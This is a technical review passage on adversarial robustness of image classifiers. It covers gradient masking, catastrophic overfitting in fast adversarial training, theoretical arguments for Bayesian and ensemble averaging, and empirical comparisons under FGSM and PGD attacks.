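| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 21.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

For the Inception v3 trained on one-step attacks, the gradient at the original image was a worse guide for an attack than a random direction. An attacker without access to this network could cause more errors by computing images on Inception v4, a separate, ordinarily trained network. Those images raised the error to 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for images computed from the network's own gradient.

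Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified more than 90% of digits correctly under the randomised attack, but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

Tramèr and colleagues instead generated some of the training attacks using other, fixed networks. Training doesn't change those networks' gradients, so the network being trained has to learn to resist the perturbations themselves. They called this "ensemble adversarial training", but it produces a single network, so it isn't evidence about averaging the predictions of several networks.

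The method reduced an Inception ResNet v2's worst error across a range of transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. The network also won the first round of a 2017 defence competition in which attackers had no access to the models. Against white-box attacks with a random step or many steps, networks trained this way did about as badly as those trained on ordinary one-step attacks.

### A worked case of gradient masking

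A bent loss surface can cause gradient masking, and so can rounding. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs shows how completely rounding can hide errors.

Multiply that classifier's weights and constant by ten. Every logit keeps its sign, so no decision changes. The image that had a logit of +2 now has one of +20, and the correct class has a probability of about $1 - 2\times10^{-9}$. In single precision, the numbers just below 1 are about $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores this probability as exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is

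$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w$$

where $w$ now holds the enlarged weights. If software computes $1-p$ from the stored value, it gets zero, so every component of the gradient is zero and so is its sign. FGSM returns the original image, and the classifier passes the test.

The earlier perturbation still works. It lowered the original logit by 4.8, so it lowers the new one by 48, from +20 to about −28, and the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of almost 100%. Multiplying the logits by ten has made the classifier's errors more confident while making it look perfectly robust on this image. Rounding makes it look just as robust on every correctly classified image whose new logit is above about 17.3, which corresponds to an original confidence of at least 85%.

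The random step that exposed the ImageNet networks doesn't help here, because a random change of 8/255 per value typically moves the enlarged logit by only about 0.9, which leaves the gradient at zero. PGD gets stuck for the same reason, however many steps it takes. But an attacker could get around this by dividing the logits by ten first, using double precision, attacking the logit directly instead of the loss, or transferring the perturbation from the original classifier. Evaluations of single networks, Bayesian networks and ensembles therefore all need several kinds of attack.

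### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training regained popularity in 2020, when Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that it could be nearly as effective as multi-step training with a fraction of the computation. They also identified a failure now known as catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply.

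*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. At the end of training, a ResNet-18 classified 80.80% of ordinary images correctly and 76.62% of those attacked with FGSM. Its accuracy was 0.00% under both PGD and AutoAttack.

The collapse can be very fast. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on FGSM images at 8/255. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The training loss showed no sign of the collapse. The only warning was that the training attack and PGD began to point in different directions. The cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200–300 batches before the collapse,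 and then to zero.

The network tended to fail first on images where the correct class had the smallest lead. Weak multi-step attacks did not reveal the collapse. Measured accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

Even FGSM can reveal the problem if the evaluator varies the perturbation budget. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to classify images at the distance where the training attack normally placed them, but not at some shorter distances.

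### Random starts, noise and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues' remedy is to add uniform noise $\eta$ of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel, compute the gradient at the noisy image, take the FGSM step from there and clip the total change back to the budget. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, write it as

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\bigl(\eta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\eta))\bigr)$$

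A later variant, N-FGSM, uses stronger noise and omits the clipping, so training images can lie outside the nominal budget. Gradient alignment, or GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at the image and at a nearby random point differ more in direction, typically $1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(x), \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\bigr)$. This keeps the loss closer to linear within the budget but requires extra gradient calculations.

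Pan compares these methods using results from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tested fast training methods under the same protocol. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 |
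| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 |
| Gradient alignment | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 |

Plain FGSM training doesn't score zero because the protocol keeps the weights from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, usually one before the collapse. The large spread for the random start suggests that it worked well in some runs and poorly in others. (The averaged weights in the last row are a running average over a single training run. They still define one network, unlike an average of several networks' predictions.)

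These remedies are less reliable on other datasets and at other perturbation budgets. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that training with either a random start or gradient alignment collapsed in all three runs, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 0.00%. Teymourian and colleagues tested N-FGSM at 8/255 on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, and measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 1.90%.

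### Competing explanations

Researchers agree that the training attack stops finding harmful changes, but they disagree about why. Teymourian and colleagues attribute this to the fixed step size, which lets the network fit one distance from each image. Their method, SORA, estimates the curvature of the loss, shortens the step when the loss curves, and draws a random step size for each input value. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.54% on PathMNIST. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it was 18.56%, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM.

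Their component tests support only part of this explanation. Removing the curvature estimate cut accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random step sizes left it almost unchanged at 45.35%. Adjusting the step to the curvature therefore seems to matter much more than randomizing its size.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a faint pattern for each class, which the network learns to recognize. This mechanism closely resembles label leaking. When they penalized perturbations for resembling their class average, training at 16/255 no longer collapsed, and the final AutoAttack accuracy was 14.76%. A penalty on unusually large weights gave 15.70%. But they found that the perturbations for different classes overlapped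 almost completely after the collapse, so any class-specific pattern can be only a small part of them.

For Mehouachi and Jabari, the problem is that a few pixels dominate the gradient $g$, while FGSM moves every pixel equally. They measure how many of the $d$ input values matter with a participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\lVert g\rVert_1}{\lVert g\rVert_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

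Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the FGSM step. For the earlier three-value gradient of (0.8, −0.3, 0.1), the ratio is 1.95 and the angle is 36°. If only about 31 of 3,072 values matter, the angle is 84°, so the step is nearly perpendicular to the steepest direction. Their remedy adjusts the norm of the training attack to this ratio.

They got this idea after observing that training collapsed with a max-norm budget of 8/255 but not with an $\ell_2$ budget of 32/255. However, an FGSM step of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, about 14 times the $\ell_2$ budget. This difference in perturbation size alone could explain why only the max-norm training collapsed.

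Pan examines the weights instead of the attack. Along a straight path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the change. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops by more than eight points. Combined with a stronger one-step training method, it reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100.

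The evidence for the reset itself is weak. Only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs triggered it, and none of the CIFAR-100 runs did, so the CIFAR-100 result comes entirely from the underlying training method. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually collapses too.

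Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, points to "abnormal" training examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, and to shortcuts inside the network that resist only the training attack. Suppressing the abnormal examples gives an AutoAttack accuracy of 47.38% on CIFAR-10 in Pan's comparison, but only 1.89% on PathMNIST in tests by Teymourian and colleagues. Disrupting the shortcuts with small changes to the weights gives 19.55% on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share, which could as easily be a result of the collapse as its cause.

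Most of these accounts are compatible. A network could drift into a region where the loss is curved, learn faint class patterns there and lose its shared features as a result. The AutoAttack figures don't show which comes first, because a remedy can work for reasons other than its stated one. In Pan's comparison, several fast methods with different rationales score within about one percentage point of each other on CIFAR-10.

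### Where multi-step training stands

PGD training works like FGSM training but searches harder for damaging changes at every step. Pan's PGD runs took about two hours each, against 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest methods that need only two passes through the network per batch. PGD training and its refinements dominate RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 on the leaderboard at 8/255.

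*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that WideResNet-94-16, a large network by Bartoldson and colleagues, ranks first on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is about 74%, while a ResNet-18 reaches roughly 50% in Pan's comparison. The top CIFAR-100 model, from 2023, was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. It correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary images and 42.67% of attacked ones. The best CIFAR-100 entry from 2020 correctly classifies 36.88% of attacked images, about six percentage points less.

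Even AutoAttack can miss errors. MeanSparse, a CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench, takes a trained network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Its accuracy is 44.78% under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but 42.25% under an attack adapted to the added operation. RobustBench uses the lower figure and ranks it second.

Three of the CIFAR-100 entries combine the outputs of two networks. The best of them, MixedNUTS, is 83.08% accurate on ordinary images, about eight points higher than the leading single network. Its robust accuracy is 41.80%, slightly lower than that network's.

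## What theory says about averaging over many networks

Under ideal conditions, the input gradients of the many networks inside a Bayesian model can cancel out, so FGSM has no direction in which to change the image. This is the strongest theoretical argument for averaging. But a model with zero gradient at an image can still make errors a short distance away, and the theorems that rule out such errors do so by assuming, without proof, most of what a practitioner would want to know.

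### How the gradients can cancel

An attack on a Bayesian neural network has to work on many networks at once. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, write FGSM for this case as

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(x, w_m)\right)$$

where the $w_m$ are sets of weights drawn from the posterior. They argue that this average tends to zero in an ideal limit, even if each network's own gradient is large. The argument has four steps:

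1. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs.
2. With unlimited data and enough hidden units, training brings the loss to zero everywhere on that surface.
3. The loss is then constant along the surface, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to it.
4. For each network with a perpendicular gradient, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. Adding a function that is zero on the surface but reverses the slope away from it gives such a network. With a flat prior the two are equally probable, so their gradients cancel.

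Suppose images have two input values and all real images have $x_2 = 0$. Near an image of class A, a network outputs $1 + a x_2$, and a positive output means class A. Every value of $a$ fits the data. Changing $x_2$ by slightly more than 0.1 flips the decision, downward if $a = 10$ and upward if $a = -10$. The average output of these two networks is 1 whatever the attacker does to $x_2$, so here averaging removes the errors as well as the gradient.

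In MNIST, for example, some pixels near the border are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A weight that multiplies such a pixel has no effect on the training outputs, so its posterior is the same as its prior, which is usually symmetric around zero. When an attacker brightens the pixel slightly, the effects on the sampled networks cancel on average. A single network may keep the weight's random initial value, which an attacker can exploit. A penalty on large weights would also remove the pixel's influence, even in a single network, by shrinking this weight to zero.

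The full argument assumes unlimited data, very large and fully trained networks, data that lie on a smooth surface, a flat prior and samples from the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues expect some protection to remain with wide Gaussian priors and approximate inference, but they know of no rigorous way to tell how close a real network is to the limit the argument assumes. In three of their four comparisons, FGSM did less damage than random changes of the same size, but later re-evaluations called this result into question.

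Under this theory, not every kind of averaging should help. The cancellation needs variation perpendicular to the data surface, but bootstrapping, which trains each network on a different resampling of the data, creates variation mainly along that surface.

### From conjecture to proof

The fourth step has a gap, because an opposite network can exist without being equally probable. A flat prior gives all weight settings equal probability, but more settings may produce one function than its mirror image. If nine sampled networks have a slope of +10 for every one with a slope of −10, the average slope is 8. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues extended the work in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), where they describe the cancellation in the 2020 paper as a conjecture and prove it for a narrower case.

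Their proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is much easier to analyse. After training, its average output is a weighted sum over the training images $x_i$:

$$\bar z(x) = \sum_i c_i\,K(x, x_i)$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. Suppose it depends only on the dot product, $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x_i)$, and all real images lie in a flat subspace. For a direction $v$ perpendicular to the subspace, $v\cdot x_i = 0$ for every training image, so the slope of $K(x,x_i)$ along $v$ is $g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i) = 0$. The average output is a weighted sum of these kernel values, so it has no gradient perpendicular to the subspace, however few training images there are.

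For some kernels the protection extends beyond the gradient. With the Gaussian kernel $K(x,x_i) = e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$, which the theorem also covers, a perpendicular step $v$ from the subspace gives

$$\bar z(x+v) = e^{-\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2}\,\bar z(x)$$

The average output shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so no perpendicular step, however large, changes the decision of a classifier that uses this sign. This is a much stronger result than a zero gradient.

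The theorem doesn't rule out attacks within the subspace. In the earlier example of a linear classifier built from a sum of training images, the harmful direction was a combination of those images, so it lies in the subspace they span and the theorem doesn't protect against it. Photographs also don't form a flat subspace, since the average of two photographs is rarely a plausible photograph. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces when only nearby training images influence a prediction, but they don't prove it.

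Cross-entropy is never negative, so it is at its minimum wherever it reaches zero, and a smooth loss has no gradient at a minimum. If every network had zero loss at an image, FGSM would fail there against each network, even without averaging. The cancellation is therefore more informative about the networks' outputs, which can be steep where the loss is flat. Bortolussi and colleagues' theorem is about these outputs.

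They tested the result on a small regression problem where the data lie on a line in a plane. For ordinarily trained networks, the average slope perpendicular to this line was 0.43 with 16 hidden units and 0.12 with 512. For Bayesian neural networks sampled with HMC, it was between 0.06 and 0.11 with 16 units and between 0.01 and 0.05 with 512, depending on the assumed noise in the data. The slopes of the individual sampled networks still varied, consistent with the theory, so an attacker who knew which network would make the prediction could exploit its slope.

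### Errors near a point with zero gradient

A zero average gradient defeats a first-order attack that starts exactly at the image. It need not protect the image against other attacks. Add a curved term that all the networks share to the earlier example:

$$f(x_2) = 1 + a\,x_2 - 200\,x_2^2$$

With $a = \pm10$ in equal proportions, the average slope at $x_2 = 0$ is still zero. But at $x_2 = \pm0.1$ the average output is −1, which is an error. From a random start at $x_2 = 0.02$, PGD would follow the average slope of −8 to the error.

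FGSM could also find this error if the sampled slopes were even slightly out of balance, because its step doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

It is hard to confirm by sampling that an average gradient is exactly zero. Suppose one component of the gradient has a standard deviation of 1 across networks and a true average of 0.1. One sampled network gives the correct sign 54% of the time, while the average over 100 networks gives it 84% of the time and the average over 1,000 gives it 99.9% of the time. Over the first 100 samples, the typical size of the estimate falls from about 1 to 0.14. An experimenter might take this as evidence that the gradient is vanishing, although the attack is getting better. Carbone and colleagues saw gradients shrink in this way on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their observation is consistent with their theorem,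 but also with a small nonzero average that FGSM could use.

### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, take a different approach that doesn't depend on how the attacker searches. They give two conditions for a Bayesian classifier:

- Its predictions don't change under any transformation that leaves the true class unchanged, such as a small shift of the image.
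- Its epistemic uncertainty is high everywhere except close to the training images and their transformed versions.

The proof is short. Take two classes and call a prediction confident if its probability is above $1-\tau$ or below $\tau$, for example with $\tau = 0.1$. An idealised network predicts every training image with full confidence. Its output is continuous, so each training image has a small ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and correct. Outside all these balls, the second condition requires the epistemic uncertainty $I$ to exceed $H(\tau)$, the entropy of a prediction with probability $\tau$. Total uncertainty is at least as large as epistemic uncertainty, so

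$$H(p) \ge I > H(\tau) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau < p < 1-\tau$$

Every input is therefore either classified correctly or given a low-confidence prediction. Gal and Smith count only confident errors as adversarial examples, so a 60% prediction for the wrong class doesn't violate the theorem, though it would still reduce robust accuracy.

The first condition keeps the model from rejecting everything new. Gal and Smith illustrate it with data on two concentric spheres, one for each class. If a model's predictions don't change under rotation, one training point from each sphere is enough to cover both completely. Nobody can list the corresponding transformations for photographs of dogs, and a model that isn't invariant to all of them may reject ordinary test images.

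The second condition, that uncertainty rises as soon as an input leaves the balls, is just as hard to check. The size of each ball depends on how quickly the prediction changes, and continuity guarantees only that its radius is positive. That radius could be far smaller than the distance between two photographs of the same dog. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a network exists. The theorem describes what a Bayesian classifier would have to achieve, but most of the difficulty lies in satisfying its assumptions.

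To get close to the ideal, they generated artificial digits (0, 1 and 4) from a model with two settings, so they could calculate how probable each image was. The uncertainty of a network sampled with HMC rose as images became less probable. An iterative attack with a budget of 0.1 changed 14% of its predicted labels, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. On a deterministic network, the attack changed 52% and the noise 3%. However, the attacker drew only one new network per gradient calculation, and an attack on a random model gets stronger with more draws.

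### Why the attacker's draws matter

An attacker who samples weights computes the change on one set of networks, and the model then makes its prediction with another. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, work out the effect of this mismatch for linear classifiers. Let $a$ be the lead of the correct class over a wrong one at prediction time, $g$ the direction that reduces this lead fastest, and $\alpha$ the angle between $g$ and the attacker's change $\delta$. The attack fails if and only if, for every wrong class, either $\cos\alpha \le 0$ or

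$$\frac{a}{\lVert g\rVert\cos\alpha} > \lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

With a lead of 2 and a gradient of length 4, the nearest decision boundary is 0.5 away. An attack at 60° to the best direction must go twice as far, and one at 90° or more never reaches the boundary. For curved classifiers, Däubener and Fischer prove a similar condition with an extra term for the curvature, but it is only sufficient and turned out to be very loose. In their tests with small changes, the linear condition predicted the accuracy under attack well.

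The formula also shows what extra samples can do for each side. Let $\mu$ be the average of $g$ over all possible networks and $s^2$ the sum of the variances of its components. If the attacker averages $n$ networks and the image has many input values, the step needed to cause an error is approximately

$$\frac{a}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}}$$

If $s^2$ is 100 times $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$, an attacker who uses one network needs a step ten times as long as an attacker who knows the average gradient exactly. The factor falls to 3.3 with 10 networks, 1.4 with 100 and 1.05 with 1,000, after which more sampling makes almost no difference.

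The number of networks used for the prediction doesn't appear in this formula. Averaging more networks makes $g$ shorter, which should help the defender, but it also reduces the angle. Däubener and Fischer show that the two effects cancel in expectation.

They also point out that the angle never reaches zero, even if the attacker takes infinitely many samples, because the prediction remains random. They regard this as a lasting advantage of random networks, but the linear case suggests that the advantage is more limited. In the example above, a perfectly informed attack is still at 84° to the best direction against a single randomly drawn network. But that network's gradient is about ten times as long as the average gradient, so the attack needs no larger a step than it would against the average of all the networks. The attacker misses an even shorter route to an error, but the random network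 is no more robust than the average.

Däubener and Fischer tested these predictions with a single gradient step under an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 on CIFAR-10. The attacker averaged 100 draws. The "infinite mixture" in the table also has random weights, but it is trained to fit the averaged prediction directly instead of approximating a Bayesian posterior. The table's figures are accuracies in percent.

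| Model | Clean, 1 prediction draw | Clean, 100 draws | Attacked, 1 prediction draw | Attacked, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network, Fashion-MNIST | 83.0 | 85.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| Infinite mixture, Fashion-MNIST | 79.2 | 85.7 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| Dropout 0.3, CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 42.6 | 42.8 |
| Dropout 0.6, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 47.2 | 47.0 |

As predicted, the number of prediction draws had little effect on accuracy under attack, except that the infinite mixture gained about three points. Using more attack draws reduced the accuracy of every model tested.

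They attribute the higher robustness of the second model in each pair to its more variable predictions and gradients. The gradient spread they report for both dropout networks rounds to zero, so it can't support this explanation. The more robust dropout network's average gradient was 16% shorter, which would help a deterministic network just as much. On Fashion-MNIST, a rough calculation from their averages suggests that sampling noise lengthened the necessary step by about 1% for the Bayesian network and 13% for the infinite mixture. Other effects of training therefore probably explain some of the difference between those two.

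### Picking one network instead of averaging

A model can also use several networks by picking one at random for each prediction, which takes only as much computation as running a single network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) distinguishes these randomised ensembles from the usual kind, which averages outputs. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), specifies that the choice must be independent of the input, because otherwise the attacker could influence it.

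Picking a network at random and averaging the networks' outputs can give very different results. Suppose an attacker can fool network 1 on 30% of images and network 2 on a different 30%. Picking at random gives an error rate of 30%, because the attacker has an even chance on 60% of the images. Averaging is wrong on all 60% if the fooled network is always the more confident one, and on none if the other network always is. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that random picking is never less robust than the least robust network in the ensemble, whereas averaging has no such guarantee.

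These error rates are for one attempt per image. An attacker who can keep resubmitting the same image will eventually get a random draw that produces an error. Averaging a fixed set of networks prevents this because the same image always gets the same output.

### The game-theoretic case for mixing

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses how to move each image. The attacker also incurs a small penalty, either for each image moved or for the distance moved.

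No pair of fixed strategies is stable in this game between attacker and defender, so no deterministic classifier is the best reply to the strongest attack against it. The attacker moves only images close enough to the decision boundary to cross it, which empties a strip on each side. Any images left in or moved into a strip belong to the class opposite its current label, so the defender's best reply is to relabel the strip. The original attack is then no longer the best one, and the attacker changes strategy.

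Pinot and colleagues then prove that, for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, mixing in a second classifier $h_2$ gives a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ alone. Here $h_2$ is the best classifier against the best attack on $h_1$, and the mixture picks $h_1$ with a suitably high probability and $h_2$ otherwise. In their small drawn example, the attacker succeeds on eight points against the original classifier and on seven after adversarial training. An even mixture reduces the expected number to 6.5.

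The proof depends on the penalty. If the penalty for moving an image is 0.2 and the model picks $h_2$ 10% of the time, a change that fools only $h_2$ gains the attacker 0.1 on average, which is less than the penalty. The theorem requires weights for which this is true. An attacker who faced no penalty would make the change anyway, and researchers normally measure robust accuracy against such an attacker.

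Pinot and colleagues also built a mixture for CIFAR-10 and measured 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single network with adversarial training. Their mixture used the adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool the second network on every image. If the first is 42% accurate under attack, the attacker can succeed at least 80% of the time on 58% of the images and 20% of the time on the rest. The expected error is then at least

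$$0.58\times0.8 + 0.42\times0.2 \approx 0.55$$

The true robust accuracy is therefore at most about 45%. The earlier attack must have missed errors, many of which Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack later found.

### When a mixture beats its best member

For two networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag give an exact answer without any penalty. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the error rates of the networks under the worst attack. Let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same change. An even mixture has an error rate of

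$$\frac{r_1+r_2-q}{2}$$

An even mixture of two networks beats the better network if and only if $q > |r_1-r_2|$. With error rates $r_1 = 50\%$ and $r_2 = 60\%$ and $q = 30\%$, the mixture's error is 40%. With $q = 5\%$ it is 52.5%, which is worse than the better network's 50%, so the defender should use only that network. An uneven mixture such as 90–10 never beats both the even mixture and the better single network.

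For larger ensembles, no mixture can have an error rate below the smallest value of $r_k/k$, where $r_k$ is the $k$th-lowest error rate among the networks. A mixture of four networks that each fail on 51% of attacked images could therefore have an error rate as low as 13%, if no single change to an image made more than one of them fail.

Real networks fall far short of this limit. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with adversarial training was 48.7% accurate under attacks with a budget of 8/255. Picking at random among four such networks, trained from different starting weights, raised accuracy to 51.4%. Training each new network against attacks on the whole mixture raised it to 52.1%. An ensemble that averages the outputs of four networks also reached about 52%, but used four times the computation per image. If the four separately trained networks were about equally robust, their theoretical limit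 was 87%, far above the measured 51.4%, so most harmful changes must fool several of them at once.

All these error rates are for the worst possible attack, which is hard to find. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) proves that checking a set of classifiers against every randomised attack is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases.

Adding noise to the input is another form of random picking, and it gives a guarantee against every attack. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, consider a classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input value. An attacked image and its original then produce overlapping distributions of noisy images, which limits how well any classifier can tell them apart. For an $\ell_2$ budget of $b$, an attack can raise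 the expected error rate by at most $2\Phi(b/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, the limit is 38 percentage points. A max-norm budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.74, which raises the limit to 92 points at the same noise level and makes the guarantee almost useless. More noise would lower the limit but cause more errors on ordinary images.

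### Whether the model has to stay random

With two classes, for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) prove this in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* and describe where to find such classifiers for random ensembles and noise injection. To see why it is true, let $m(x)$ be the probability that the random model predicts class A, and build a deterministic classifier that predicts A whenever $m(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose an attacker can lower $m$ to 0.7 for an image of class A. The random model then fails 30% of the time, and the deterministic classifier fails for thresholds of 0.7 and above, which are 30% of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same is true of every image, so the average error over all thresholds equals the random model's error, and at least one threshold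 does as well or better.

This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which shows that for a fixed deterministic classifier, there is a better mixture. Ordinary training may never produce the classifier with the best threshold.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a practical way to remove the randomness, which is to fix the random draws in advance and take a majority vote among the resulting classifiers. If a change to the input fools 40% of all possible classifiers, a vote among 101 drawn at random is wrong about 2% of the time, but if it fools 60%, the vote is almost always wrong. This calculation applies to an attacker who doesn't know the fixed draws. An attacker who knows them can search for a change that fools 51 of the 101 classifiers.

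Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to argue that random classifiers can be more robust than deterministic ones when there are three or more classes. Take three equally common images of different classes, and suppose that an attacker can turn any two of them into the same altered image. A deterministic classifier has to give each of the three altered images one label, so it can protect at most one original, and its robust accuracy is at most one third. A random classifier can choose evenly between the two possible labels for each altered image. The attacker then succeeds half the time on every original, so robust accuracy rises to one half.

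## Comparisons of deterministic, Bayesian and ensembled networks under FGSM

Most direct comparisons of single and averaged networks rely heavily on FGSM, and their results conflict. Bayesian networks kept more than 90% accuracy in one test and less than 7% in another. One reason is that an attack on a model made of many networks can follow the gradient of one member, the average gradient over all members, or the gradient of a network outside the model. The same model can look weak or strong depending on this choice.

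### Attacking one member or the whole ensemble

The 2014 ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of MNIST digits when FGSM targeted all its members, and still misclassified 87.9% when FGSM targeted only one. Each network had its own random seed for the initial weights, dropout masks and choice of training batches.

The attack on one member changed the digits using only that network's gradient. The ensemble's error was still close to the 89.4% of a single network attacked through its own gradient. If only the targeted network had reacted badly, the other eleven would have outweighed it, so the twelve networks must have shared most of their weaknesses. The test measured only error rates, so it doesn't show whether averaging made the wrong answers less confident.

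In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2017) found a larger benefit. They built ensembles of ten small convolutional networks in four ways and attacked each ensemble with FGSM, using either one member's gradient or the average gradient of all ten. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent, and "single" means one network attacked using its own gradient.

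| How the members differ | MNIST, single | MNIST, ensemble, one gradient | MNIST, ensemble, average gradient | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, ensemble, one gradient | CIFAR-10, ensemble, average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 37.9 | 61.0 | 45.2 | 17.8 | 45.4 | 33.0 |
| Slightly different designs | 35.2 | 56.8 | 46.1 | 16.4 | 43.4 | 31.4 |
| Resampled training data | 40.5 | 67.4 | 57.2 | 18.2 | 47.9 | 35.7 |
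| Noise added to training data | 55.9 | 78.2 | 70.4 | 29.7 | 61.0 | 47.1 |

For the ensembles in the first row, averaging seems to add 23 points on MNIST and 28 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker uses only one member's gradient. When the attacker uses the average gradient, the gains shrink to 7 and 15 points. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit on MNIST, and nearly half on CIFAR-10, therefore came from basing the attack on only one of the ten networks.

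Resampling the training data helped more than different initial weights alone, especially on MNIST. This result fits poorly with the theory of Carbone and colleagues, which predicts that resampling creates the wrong kind of variation to protect against gradient attacks. Different initial weights can't explain the extra gain, because the members of the ensembles in the first row had them too.

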